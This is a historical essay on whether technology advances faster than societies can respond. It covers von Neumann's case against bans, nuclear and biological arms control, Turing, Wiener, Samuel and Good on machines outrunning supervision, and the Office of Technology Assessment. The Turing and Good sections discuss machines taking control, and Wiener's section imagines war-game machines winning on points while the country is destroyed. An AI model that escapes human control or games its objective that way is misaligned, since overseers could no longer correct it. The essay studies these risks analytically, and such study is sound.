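In 1933 a committee appointed by President Hoover, for which Ogburn had directed the research, warned of grave maladjustments without "a speeding up of social invention or a slowing down of mechanical invention" (quoted in Kevles). Either would narrow the gap between technical change and people's response to it. Ogburn wanted a faster response, while Burroughs's holiday would have stopped the technical change.

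A halt to research delays even inventions that nobody has foreseen. If the laboratories had closed in 1927, the neutron would have been discovered later, whether or not anyone had predicted it. Ogburn's watch on inventions helps only with those that forecasters notice in time. But a halt stops sulfa drugs as well as bombs, so an unnecessary one would have led to deaths. A watch requires few resources and deprives nobody of anything, and a mistaken forecast wastes only some officials' time.

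A ten-year halt would also have narrowed the gap only if people had used the time to improve their laws and conduct. Stopping new kinds of machinery in 1880 would not by itself have given injured American workers a better law, but it would have kept them from adding to the workers' injuries while the workers campaigned for one.

Speeding up institutions has its own dangers. Kevles describes Howard Scott, who was briefly famous in 1932 for a system he called Technocracy. Scott wanted technicians to run the American economy and to value goods by the energy needed to make them, and he promised a sixteen-hour working week. Bankers and future officials of Roosevelt's government invited him to lunch, but his ideas did not hold up under close examination. A country that had adopted them quickly, to keep up with its machines, would have regretted it. Laws change slowly partly because people take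 time to check whether the new law is any good.

The greater weakness in Ogburn's approach is that it treats late responses mainly as a problem of knowledge. In his own example, Americans had known for decades that factories were maiming people, but they lacked enough votes, and sympathetic enough courts, to change the law. The subcommittee partly recognised this in 1937, when it named inertia, prejudice and the difficulty of acting together as obstacles at least as serious as lack of knowledge, but most of its recommendations were for more study.

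Ogburn warned in the report that the mechanical cotton picker might be catastrophic for Black farm workers in the South. He asked whether the people it displaced would move to northern and western cities and whether governments would act in time. Around five million Black Americans left the South between 1940 and 1970. The picker was only one of the causes, along with wartime jobs, segregation and farm subsidies that paid landowners to plant less. But the machine, the loss of work and the migration came much as he had feared, and the federal government did little to prepare despite years of warning.

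## John von Neumann against banning technologies

John von Neumann thought technology was advancing dangerously fast, but that banning parts of it would not solve the problem. He was a Hungarian-born mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton who had worked on the atomic and hydrogen bombs and on the first electronic computers. His essay *Can We Survive Technology?* appeared in the business magazine *Fortune* in June 1955. The Free Press, an American news site, places it in a series called "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980", most of which was much more cheerful. *Fortune* called von Neumann's outlook "constructive pessimism" in a note on him.

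By then he also sat on the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, and chaired a committee on intercontinental missiles. He knew from experience how weapons research worked, but he was hardly a neutral judge of whether to stop it.

### Running out of room

Since the eighteenth century, industry had made transport and communication much faster. Von Neumann thought people had mostly used this speed to cover more ground rather than to finish sooner, because human reaction times and habits determine how long most tasks take. Suppose a government can control whatever its officials can reach in ten hours. Replacing coaches that travel at 10 kilometres an hour with trains that travel at 60 extends their reach from 100 kilometres to 600, which makes the area thirty-six times as large.

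Von Neumann called the expansion of territories and political units a safety factor because it had absorbed the tensions that new technology created. But no two places on earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. Once officials can travel at 2,000 kilometres an hour, they can reach any place within ten hours, and greater speed makes things happen sooner without extending their reach.

Von Neumann first saw the danger of fast-advancing technology in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and he expected existing nations soon to be as vulnerable as Manhattan would have been in a war fought with the weapons of 1900. He feared that even a minor invention in nuclear weapons could decide a war before the other side devised a countermeasure. In "Defense in Atomic War", a shorter piece from about the same time, he added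 that if an enemy had fifty tricks, defenders who could counter every one would still lose unless they could do so almost instantly. The danger comes from the response lag, the time a society needs to notice a threat, decide what to do and put the decision into effect.

Von Neumann attributed the crisis to "the rapidity of progress" and its probable further acceleration. His argument explains why past success in adapting might be a poor guide to the future. Henry Adams had observed that society had always managed to react to new forces. Von Neumann would answer that society had always had room to expand and was now losing it.

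### Energy, automation and climate

Three of von Neumann's examples were peaceful, including nuclear reactors. Reactors were only fifteen years old, and for most of that time engineers had built them to make plutonium for bombs. He thought a decade of large-scale industrial work would make them far cheaper, and that energy might be free within a few decades.

Von Neumann traced automation from the governor on Watt's steam engine to computers with as many as 10,000 vacuum tubes, which performed millions of operations a second and made only a few errors a day or week. In "Defense in Atomic War" he estimated that the overall capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a thousandfold increase in ten years.

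His third example was deliberate control of the climate. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Dust from the Krakatoa eruption of 1883 stayed in the stratosphere for about three years, and if it had stayed for fifteen it might have cooled the world by six degrees. The last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present. Spreading a thin layer of coloured matter on ice fields might also melt them, at roughly the cost of building the railways. Measures in the Arctic could change the weather in temperate countries, so he expected climate control to tie nations' affairs together more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war had.

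His forecasts were mixed. Energy is not free and nobody controls the climate, but unplanned warming from carbon dioxide has become a serious problem. His argument about the earth's limited size fits missiles and climate change, which can affect people on the other side of the world, better than it fits automatic factories, which mainly affect their own workers and competitors. Automation could still advance too fast for people to adjust, but the size of the earth would not be the main reason.

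### Why he rejected bans

Von Neumann called the prohibition of especially dangerous technologies a "pseudosolution". He argued that technologies and their underlying sciences are so interdependent that, in the long run, stopping any one of them would require ending all technical progress. A reactor can power a city or make plutonium, and the knowledge needed to prevent a drought could also be used to cause one. He thought the most useful techniques could also be the most destabilising, because both effects come from their power.

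Von Neumann cited military secrecy as evidence. Officials had tried hard to separate classified research from open research, but the separation lasted "perhaps half a decade". He expected any division between useful and harmful subjects to disappear within ten years. A few years of secrecy can still help an army, but a ban would have to last longer than that to work.

A ban would also have to be enforced worldwide, because a country that secretly kept a forbidden technique could gain a military advantage over those that gave it up. Von Neumann thought an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled their conflicts, in which case the ban would hardly be needed.

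His last reason, which he thought the most important, was that banning invention went against the whole spirit of industrial civilisation. People might accept a ban after the disasters they feared had happened, but even the world wars had not disillusioned them enough to do so. The worst-hit countries had rebuilt their industries with remarkable energy.

Adams had thought resistance was futile because he saw acceleration as a law of nature. Von Neumann's reasons against bans depend on how research, governments and public opinion work, so readers can check them against later events.

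### Patience when time is short

Von Neumann would have preferred to eliminate war, but he doubted that fear of destruction would be enough, since revulsion after the First World War had not prevented the Second. The remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made day to day or year to year. People would also need new political forms, though he declined to design them because early guesses about the effects of technology are usually wrong. He asked people for "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

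Von Neumann's advice to judge case by case leaves more room to correct mistakes than a grand plan would. But he had also argued that weapons could change faster than defenders could respond, and case-by-case judgment takes time. He didn't say who should watch for trouble or how they could gain that time. Decisions that each look sensible can also lead to a result nobody would have chosen. The United States had about 2,400 nuclear warheads in 1955 and more than 31,000 in 1967, as it and the Soviet Union each responded to what it thought the other was building.

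Von Neumann ended by hoping that humanity would survive, as it had survived similar tests before, though his own point that the safety factor was vanishing weakens that hope.

### What "singularity" meant

After von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, wrote a memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

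In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x falls towards zero, and has no value at zero. Steady doubling never produces such a point, because a computer whose capacity doubles every year still has a finite capacity on every date. But if the first doubling took ten years and each later one took half as long as the one before, there would be infinitely many doublings within twenty years. No real machine could do this, so the singularity is best understood as a sign that the trend must break down.

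In mathematics, an "essential" singularity is a point near which a function comes as close as you like to every possible value. Ulam may have meant this, or just "fundamental". Either way, he was describing a limit beyond which ordinary life could not continue, and he wrote only that progress seemed to be approaching it. He gave no date and mentioned no superhuman machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later made the word famous as a name for the creation of such machines, but his *Technological Singularity* (1993) notes that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of normal progress instead.

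The memoir also gives a reason to treat von Neumann's fears with some caution. Ulam recalled that von Neumann had predicted the events of the Second World War remarkably well, but afterwards wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once. By 1955 von Neumann was more careful, and called it presumptuous to say whether war would come before 1980.

### Which restraints the argument leaves open

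Von Neumann argued that banning one dangerous technique is unlikely to resolve the whole crisis. But a measure can still be worth taking if it prevents some deaths or gains a few years.

Von Neumann's objections apply most strongly to a permanent ban on one line of research while related research continues, which is close to what the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in 2000. A general halt, like the Bishop of Ripon's ten-year holiday, wouldn't require separating useful research from harmful research, but it would still have to be enforced. His argument is weaker against temporary delay, since he granted that even a few years' gain could matter in military secrecy. Limits on the number of weapons, on testing or on use don't require suppressing the underlying science.

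His evidence from secrecy is also weaker than it looks. One spy, or one scientist working independently, can end a secret, but a ban on building something large can last long after everyone knows how to build it. The basic principles of the atomic bomb have been public for decades, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because the material is hard to make and inspectors watch the plants that could make it.

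### The test ban of 1963

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, the explosion was about fifteen megatons, almost double what the designers expected, and its fallout gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. On 10 May 1955, weeks before von Neumann's essay appeared, the Soviet Union proposed ending nuclear tests as part of a disarmament plan.

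The negotiations took eight years, mainly because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States wanted at least seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article about verifying limits on AI, points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a finding from seismology. Inspectors who could detect cheating could also spy.

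The three nuclear powers stopped testing from late 1958, without a treaty or any authority to enforce the halt. France, which had not joined them, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. The United States followed within two weeks. The moratorium lasted almost three years, which is evidence that rivals can pause together, but the Soviet Union gave the other side almost no warning before ending it.

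In 1963 negotiators for the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped underground tests from the proposed ban and finished a treaty in ten days. The three countries agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations with its own equipment. The treaty has no international verification, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)*.

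The treaty also covers peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those engineers hoped to use to dig harbours and canals. Nobody could reliably tell them from weapons tests, so the negotiators banned both. This was a practical answer to von Neumann's problem that a technology's useful and harmful applications cannot be separated, and little was lost because few people depended on peaceful explosions.

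The 1963 treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, even though France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Von Neumann had been wrong if he thought that a useful ban required a world authority or an end to the conflict between the countries involved. But the treaty did little to slow the improvement of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after it than before, nearly all underground, and a 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests has still not entered into force.

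### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further, because it prohibited developing and possessing a whole class of weapons. President Nixon had already renounced them for the United States in 1969, when his advisers doubted their military value. The treaty text published by the U.S. Department of State bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. It also protects the exchange of materials and knowledge for preventing disease, so governments can forbid the weapons without banning microbiology.

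But somebody still has to find out what a laboratory is being used for. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. The treaty now has 187 member states but no formal system for verifying compliance, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies on security agreements. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself.

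The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty but, after signing it, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least sixty-six people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted only in 1992 that the programme had existed. Peaceful research gave cover to the programme, which was the kind of cheating von Neumann had predicted.

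Verification has worked better for nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two major ones for other weapons. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists weapons that countries have limited without a formal agreement, including neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation.

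How closely useful and harmful techniques are linked differs between technologies and can change, though von Neumann treated it as much the same everywhere. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched satellites and long-range missiles with the same boosters from similar pads. The Americans wanted inspections of both kinds of site before they would freeze missile numbers, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s most long-range missiles stood in underground silos, while the rockets that launched satellites had become larger and still used open pads. The Americans could tell them apart by satellite, and in 1972 the two countries limited their missile launchers without giving up space flight.

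## Turing, Wiener and Good on machines that outrun supervision

Von Neumann treated computers as one of several technologies advancing dangerously fast. Three other mathematicians asked whether computers in particular might outrun the people in charge of them. Alan Turing had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936 and was using one in Manchester by 1951. Norbert Wiener, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. I. J. Good, a British statistician, had worked with Turing on German codes during the war. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler.

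### Turing on the radio

Turing gave two radio talks about thinking machines in 1951. He wrote *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) for The '51 Society, a BBC programme from Manchester in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. He argued that people could build machines that behaved very much like a human mind, and that they should educate such machines through experience. Towards the end he said that intellectuals would object to such machines for fear of losing their jobs, but would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying.

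*AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a passage in which Turing called it probable that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

Turing's two reasons explain why machines might keep improving. When a human expert dies, students have to learn from scratch most of what the expert knew, while a machine could keep its knowledge and pass it on. But neither reason shows how fast machines would improve, so "not long" could mean a year or a century. Turing also did not propose doing anything about this improvement.

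His other talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", went out on 15 May 1951 on the Third Programme, the BBC's intellectual station. Jones (2004) puts the station's typical audience at around 90,000 in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. Turing asked where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they did. He said that even if they kept it subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility of pigs or rats overtaking us, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and said it could certainly give us anxiety.

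Readers disagree about how worried Turing was. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes the broadcast as a warning, and *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists the lecture as an early argument that machines might take over soon after they begin to think. But Oxford University Press's *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* presents him as a satirist mocking the newspapers' panic about electronic brains. On this reading, he signalled his irony by citing Butler's satire and called the prospect remote.

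Each reading omits evidence against it. Wilks leaves out the pigs and rats and the word "remote", so the passage sounds graver than it was. The Oxford article combines the two talks. The pigs, the rats and the power switch come from the broadcast, while the reference to *Erewhon* comes from the lecture, so that reference can't show that the broadcast lines were ironic. The article also quotes "remote" without "but not astronomically remote". Turing was certainly joking in places, but he also told his listeners that he could not offer the usual comfort that machines would always lack some human trait. He probably regarded the danger as real but distant.

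The lecture and the broadcast are consistent on timing, since machine thinking might be far off and still develop quickly once it began. That would make it hard to decide when to act, because there would be little sign of progress for a long period and then little time to respond.

Turing's estimates of when it might begin also varied. In the broadcast he thought that by the end of the century it would probably be extremely difficult to tell a suitably programmed machine from a person by their typed answers. A year later, according to the Oxford article, he said a computer would need at least a hundred years to pass his test.

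### Criticism that comes too late

Turing's power switch works only if someone knows when to use it. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, explained why people might not know in time. He accepted that they can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build. But understanding it may take them longer than the machine needs to finish its work, so their criticism of it "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

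Wiener compared this with driving. A driver who sees a wall may hit it before he can react and stop. Wiener also described a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand up because his nerves do not carry signals about the position of his limbs. In the same way, people might have a working off switch but lack the information they need to know when to press it.

Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory that runs automatically for maximum production. Its owner could go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener gave no figures, but suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and customers buy 60,000. The unsold stock grows by 40,000 a day. An owner who checks once a week finds 280,000 extra bottles, while one who finds out after 180 days has 7.2 million.

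Now suppose the owner installs machinery that makes a million bottles a day, while customers still buy 60,000. The surplus reaches 7.2 million in under eight days. A weekly check was frequent enough for the old factory, but now it comes almost too late. Wiener meant this when he wrote that understanding should develop *pari passu* with performance, or at the same pace.

The owner could have prevented most of the loss either by checking more often or by telling the factory to make only as many bottles as people would buy. Wiener thought the instruction mattered most when nobody could intervene in time. In that case, he wrote, people had better be "quite sure" that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. He recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

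Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had a failure much like the bottle factory's in August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a faulty program sent more than four million orders to the stock market while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The staff could have stopped the program at any time, but they took most of those 45 minutes to find out what was wrong.

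### Speed of operation and speed of improvement

The argument from pace concerns how quickly a machine improves, not how quickly it works. The trading program worked fast but was not improving. Wiener's car and bottle factory are examples of machines working quickly, but he also wrote about machines that improve, and he moved between the two kinds of speed without distinguishing them.

Wiener's main example of improvement was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple program gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom to move, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program periodically reviews its past games and changes the weights to fit the games it won. Tricks that used to beat it may then fail. He reported that after ten to twenty hours of play and training, such programs were clearly better than the people who had written them. Friends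 of his expected a machine to play master chess within 10 to 25 years. In 1983, 23 years later, the machine Belle reached a master's rating in the United States.

Machines that work fast and machines that improve fast call for different precautions. If a machine is fast but does not change, engineers can take their time testing it before they start it, and can rely on what they learn. They can also fit a device that shuts it off when the stock of bottles gets too large. If a machine is improving, their knowledge of it goes out of date. Even if an improving chess program takes an hour over each move, a study of its play from last month may be a poor guide to how it plays now.

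Faster operation can also speed up improvement, because a faster computer plays more practice games in a day. Improvement can in turn make fast operation more dangerous. When a machine does a simple job, a person can usually see afterwards what went wrong and fix it. As machines take on harder jobs, people need longer to understand what the machines did, and mistakes can do more harm. If people's ability to check does not improve too, the response lag grows relative to the time in which a machine can do damage. Wiener's examples of fast operation support the argument from pace only when this further step is added.

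Wiener expected that generals would use learning machines to decide when to fire missiles. The machines would have to learn from war games rather than real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of those to teach them would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning a game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. Wiener added that weapons change so much that experience of one kind of war would be out of date before anyone had gathered enough of it.

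In the last part of his paper, Wiener discussed science, which moves more slowly than a person. Fifty years in the development of science, he wrote, are like a day in one person's life. A scientist sees only a small part of the process and cannot easily tell whether it serves the ends he believes in. So a great difference in speed makes control difficult, whichever side is faster. Wiener concluded that scientists cannot always assume that it is better to "rush ahead" in using their new powers, and that they must use their imagination to examine where those powers may lead.

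This is a modest request for a kind of monitoring. Wiener didn't propose a halt or a public body to keep watch. If machines did advance faster than people's understanding of them, understanding could catch up only if people studied the machines faster or used them more slowly, and he didn't say which he would choose. He had practised restraint himself in 1947, when he publicly refused to supply one of his papers to an engineer working on missiles and said he would not publish work that might do harm in the hands of militarists. His refusal alone could hardly have slowed the development of missiles.

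### What Wiener said about Butler

Wiener wrote that people had flatly rejected Butler's predictions that machines might take control because they assumed that a machine can only put out what someone has put in. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* says he noted that the predictions had not come true, but he said only that people rejected them. He added that the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer as machines become more efficient and operate at a "higher psychological level".

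Wiener thought Butler had made this prediction seriously, although Butler had told Darwin that the theory was obviously absurd. Wiener also claimed that the machines of Butler's time involved only power, not thinking or communication. That is too simple, because the treatise in *Erewhon* mentions engines that do sums faster and more accurately than people, and discusses the steam engine's self-adjusting governor. Wiener should have remembered the governor, because he had named cybernetics after the Greek word for a steersman, from which "governor" also comes. But he was right that computers in 1960 could do far more than any machine Butler had seen.

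Wiener feared control by machines for a different reason from Butler, whose treatise relies on people's growing dependence on machines and on competition between owners. Wiener pointed to a contradiction in slavery. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and completely obedient, but the two do not go together. Wiener supposed that many clever Greek slaves had really managed their Roman owners. The comparison is weak because the Greek had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, while a machine might be very intelligent at its work and have none.

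### Arthur Samuel's reply

Freethink reports that newspapers called Wiener a new and better-educated Samuel Butler. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In extracts from Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from occasional faults, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. To think otherwise, he wrote, one must believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion.

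Samuel's reply works well against the comparison with slaves, but it does not address the bottle factory, which could ruin its owner without having a will. The factory does exactly what someone told it to do, and the danger is that the instruction is wrong and people check too late. Samuel and Wiener could have agreed that the fault was human and still have disagreed about whether there was anything to fear.

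The claim that a machine can produce only what people put into it was much older. Ada Lovelace had written that Babbage's Analytical Engine could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Jones shows that three speakers in the BBC's 1951 series on computers each took a different view of her remark. The physicist Douglas Hartree accepted it. Max Newman, the mathematician who had started the Manchester computer project, had doubts, because even a fairly short program can become so complex in operation that its author cannot predict what it will do. Turing rejected the usual interpretation. He agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, but said there was no need to suppose that "we know what we are doing" when we give the orders.

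Samuel's draughts program is a good test of his claim, and it was evidently the kind of program Wiener had in mind. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) explains that the program learned in two ways, by storing past positions and their outcomes and by improving its method of judging new positions. By 1964 it consistently beat Samuel. In his 1959 account, Samuel wrote that he had given it a list of features that might matter, but had not specified how much weight each should have, or even whether each was good or bad for the player.

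Samuel put in the method by which the program found its weights, and in that sense everything came from him. But he did not put in the weights themselves, because he didn't know them. His sentence is true if it means that the program followed his rules, but false if it means that he could have predicted how it would play, which is the kind of prediction that someone supervising a machine needs to be able to make.

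Samuel came close to stating Wiener's difficulty. Burck reports Samuel's explanation that the program won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel meant this as reassurance that the program used no knowledge beyond human reach. But nobody can check an analysis by hand before the next move if doing so would take years. Though harmless in draughts, this would matter a great deal in the war Wiener described.

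Samuel also predicted that programs would one day write other programs and design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. People would need a still better understanding of thinking to do that, so they would "necessarily be on top". He allowed that a machine as complex as the brain might be an exception and act independently, but he thought such a machine about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck adds an estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than a billion billion dollars, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. But the article's own figures of ten billion cells and an average of a hundred connections each give a cost of about $10 billion, roughly a hundred million times less.

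The exception turned out to be the important case, because today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, in which training adjusts the strengths of a vast number of connections. Their developers choose the design, the data and the training method, much as Samuel chose his list of features, but they only partly understand how a finished system arrives at its answers. Samuel thought nobody could build an intelligent machine without first understanding it. Instead, performance has improved faster than understanding, as Wiener had feared.

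Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that events had shown his fears to be "largely unjustified". He also admitted that computers had far exceeded Wiener's expectations in handling information, and thought Wiener would have worried even more had he foreseen this. Twenty peaceful years were fair evidence against anyone who had expected disaster by 1981, but Wiener had given no date, and his warning was about machines that operated at a higher level than any built in that time.

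### Good's intelligence explosion

Samuel thought that people would have to teach machines to design better machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, asked what would happen if machines became better than people at designing machines. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good had already described the idea in 1959, along with the need to give such machines aims that were friendly to humans.

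Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

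Good also thought that ultraintelligent machines would soon follow machines as intelligent as people. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes his answer to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable, without offering a calculation, that doubling the cost could make it ultraintelligent. If so, people would have little time to get used to machines that were their equals.

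The explosion does not follow from the definition alone, because better designers produce faster progress only if the remaining improvements do not become too hard to find. Suppose a machine with twice the ability does research twice as fast, and the first doubling of ability takes four years. The time each later doubling takes then depends on how much more research it needs than the one before.

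| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One and a half times as much | 4 years | 3 years | 2.25 years | about 1.7 years |
| Twice as much | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Three times as much | 4 years | 6 years | 9 years | 13.5 years |

Only the top row shows an explosion. In the bottom row, machines keep designing better machines, but progress slows down. Research may also have to wait for experiments, new chips or electricity, which a cleverer designer can't always speed up. Good didn't discuss which row was realistic, so "unquestionably" was too strong. But he gave a definite reason why improvement might speed up, which Henry Adams had not done. He also went much further than Disraeli's remark about machines making machines, because he described machines doing the design as well as the manufacturing.

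AI systems already help to improve AI systems. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which the company's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the system develops the best versions further. It found a better way to divide up a calculation used in training Gemini, which made that piece of code 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. About sixty-nine successive savings of that size would halve the training time.

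AlphaEvolve is a small example of the loop that Good described, but people chose the problem and the tests. AI has since taken on much more of the programming and research at the companies that develop it, but people still set the goals and check a good deal of the work, so machines are not yet designing their successors without human help. To know whether an intelligence explosion had begun, one would need to see each round of improvement arrive sooner than the last because machines helped, and not only because companies had bought more computers.

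### Why Good wanted the machine soon

Although Good expected machines to leave human intelligence far behind, his paper begins by calling for one to be built soon: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He wrote that such machines would create social problems but might also solve them, along with the problems created by "microbes and men". Barrat thinks Good had the nuclear arms race, war and pollution in mind, and connects this hope with Good's experience of the Second World War, when computing machines helped to defeat Germany.

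Good's advice to build the machine early depends on weighing its dangers against the risks of delay, which the argument from pace often leaves out. Delay is risky if people face other dangers that they can't deal with unaided, and in 1965, three years after the Cuban missile crisis, that possibility was hard to dismiss. But Good also needed to show that those dangers were greater than the danger from the machine, and that the machine would reduce them. A machine that cured diseases but did nothing to slow the arms race would not have supported his case.

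Good saw the danger from the machine. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people who quote Good often leave out this condition, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* prints the sentence without it.

Good's condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, is harder to meet than it sounds. If the machine is not docile, its advice may be false, and people would have to judge that advice without being as clever as the machine. When an answer is much easier to check than to find, as a mathematical proof can be, the machine could help people control it even if they did not trust it. Advice about how a machine will behave in new situations is harder to check, and people would have to check it before the next, more powerful machine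 was ready. Good's condition therefore runs into the problem Wiener raised, of keeping people's understanding of a machine in step with its performance.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. In 1998, at eighty-two, he wrote a short account of his life in the third person to accompany an award. Barrat reports that in it Good recalled the first sentence of his paper and said he now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". He thought that international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and that we were lemmings.

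Good never recommended restraint. In 1965 he thought delay would be dangerous, and by 1998 he thought nobody could bring it about. His later reason was rivalry between countries, which resembles Butler's account of rivalry between manufacturers. Such rivalry is a serious obstacle, but the nuclear test ban of 1963 shows that rivals can sometimes overcome it.

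## Technology assessment and the Collingridge dilemma

Norbert Wiener wanted scientists to imagine where their new powers might lead, but he didn't assign anyone to find out. In 1972 the United States Congress created a small agency to do this, the Office of Technology Assessment. It resembled the permanent watch on inventions recommended in the 1937 report, and it lasted twenty-three years. In 1980 David Collingridge, of the University of Aston in Birmingham, England, argued that any such watch might not work, because people learn what is wrong with a technology only after it has become hard to change.

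### The case for early warning

Senator Edward Bartlett proposed a science office for Congress in 1963. "The scientific revolution proceeds faster and faster", he said, in a speech quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The president had scientists to advise him, but congressional committees often relied on the people who would spend the money if Congress approved a project.

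Bartlett mentioned the speed of technological change, but he and his allies were at least as worried about the president. In the 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that the executive agencies' experts left Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned", a complaint that did not depend on how fast technology was advancing.

The journalist Alvin Toffler argued for regulating the speed of change in his bestseller *Future Shock* (1970), which described the distress people suffer from "too much change in too short a time". He divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of sixty-two years each. People spent 650 of these in caves, he wrote, and most of the goods in daily use came from the latest one. He thought stopping technical progress would be foolish, but he wanted companies and governments to examine major innovations before releasing them, and a public "technology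 ombudsman" to investigate complaints.

Toffler argued that rapid change makes people ill, relying partly on studies in which sailors who had recently been through many life changes later fell sick more often. But the changes that counted most in this research included divorce and the death of a spouse, which long predate computers. The studies supported a link between upheaval and illness, but they didn't show that technology caused most of the upheaval.

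Congress made it the new office's basic function to provide "early indications" of the probable good and bad effects of technology. The office could study technologies and warn about them, but it had no power to restrain them.

### How the office worked

A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, supervised the office. A committee chair or the board could request a study, or the director could start one after consulting the board. The staff then usually assembled a panel of outside experts and interested parties, hired contractors for specialised work and sent drafts to reviewers. A large study often took one to two years. The report compared policies without recommending one, which helped the office serve both parties.

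The second director, Russell Peterson, wanted to set his own broad agenda, with subjects ranging from space to the effects of technology on employment. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* describes this as closer to the original idea of technology assessment. But members of the board resented his independence, and he left after barely a year. His successor, John Gibbons, went back to answering requests from committees. This was politically safer, but it made very early warnings less likely, because committees tend to ask about technologies that people are already arguing about.

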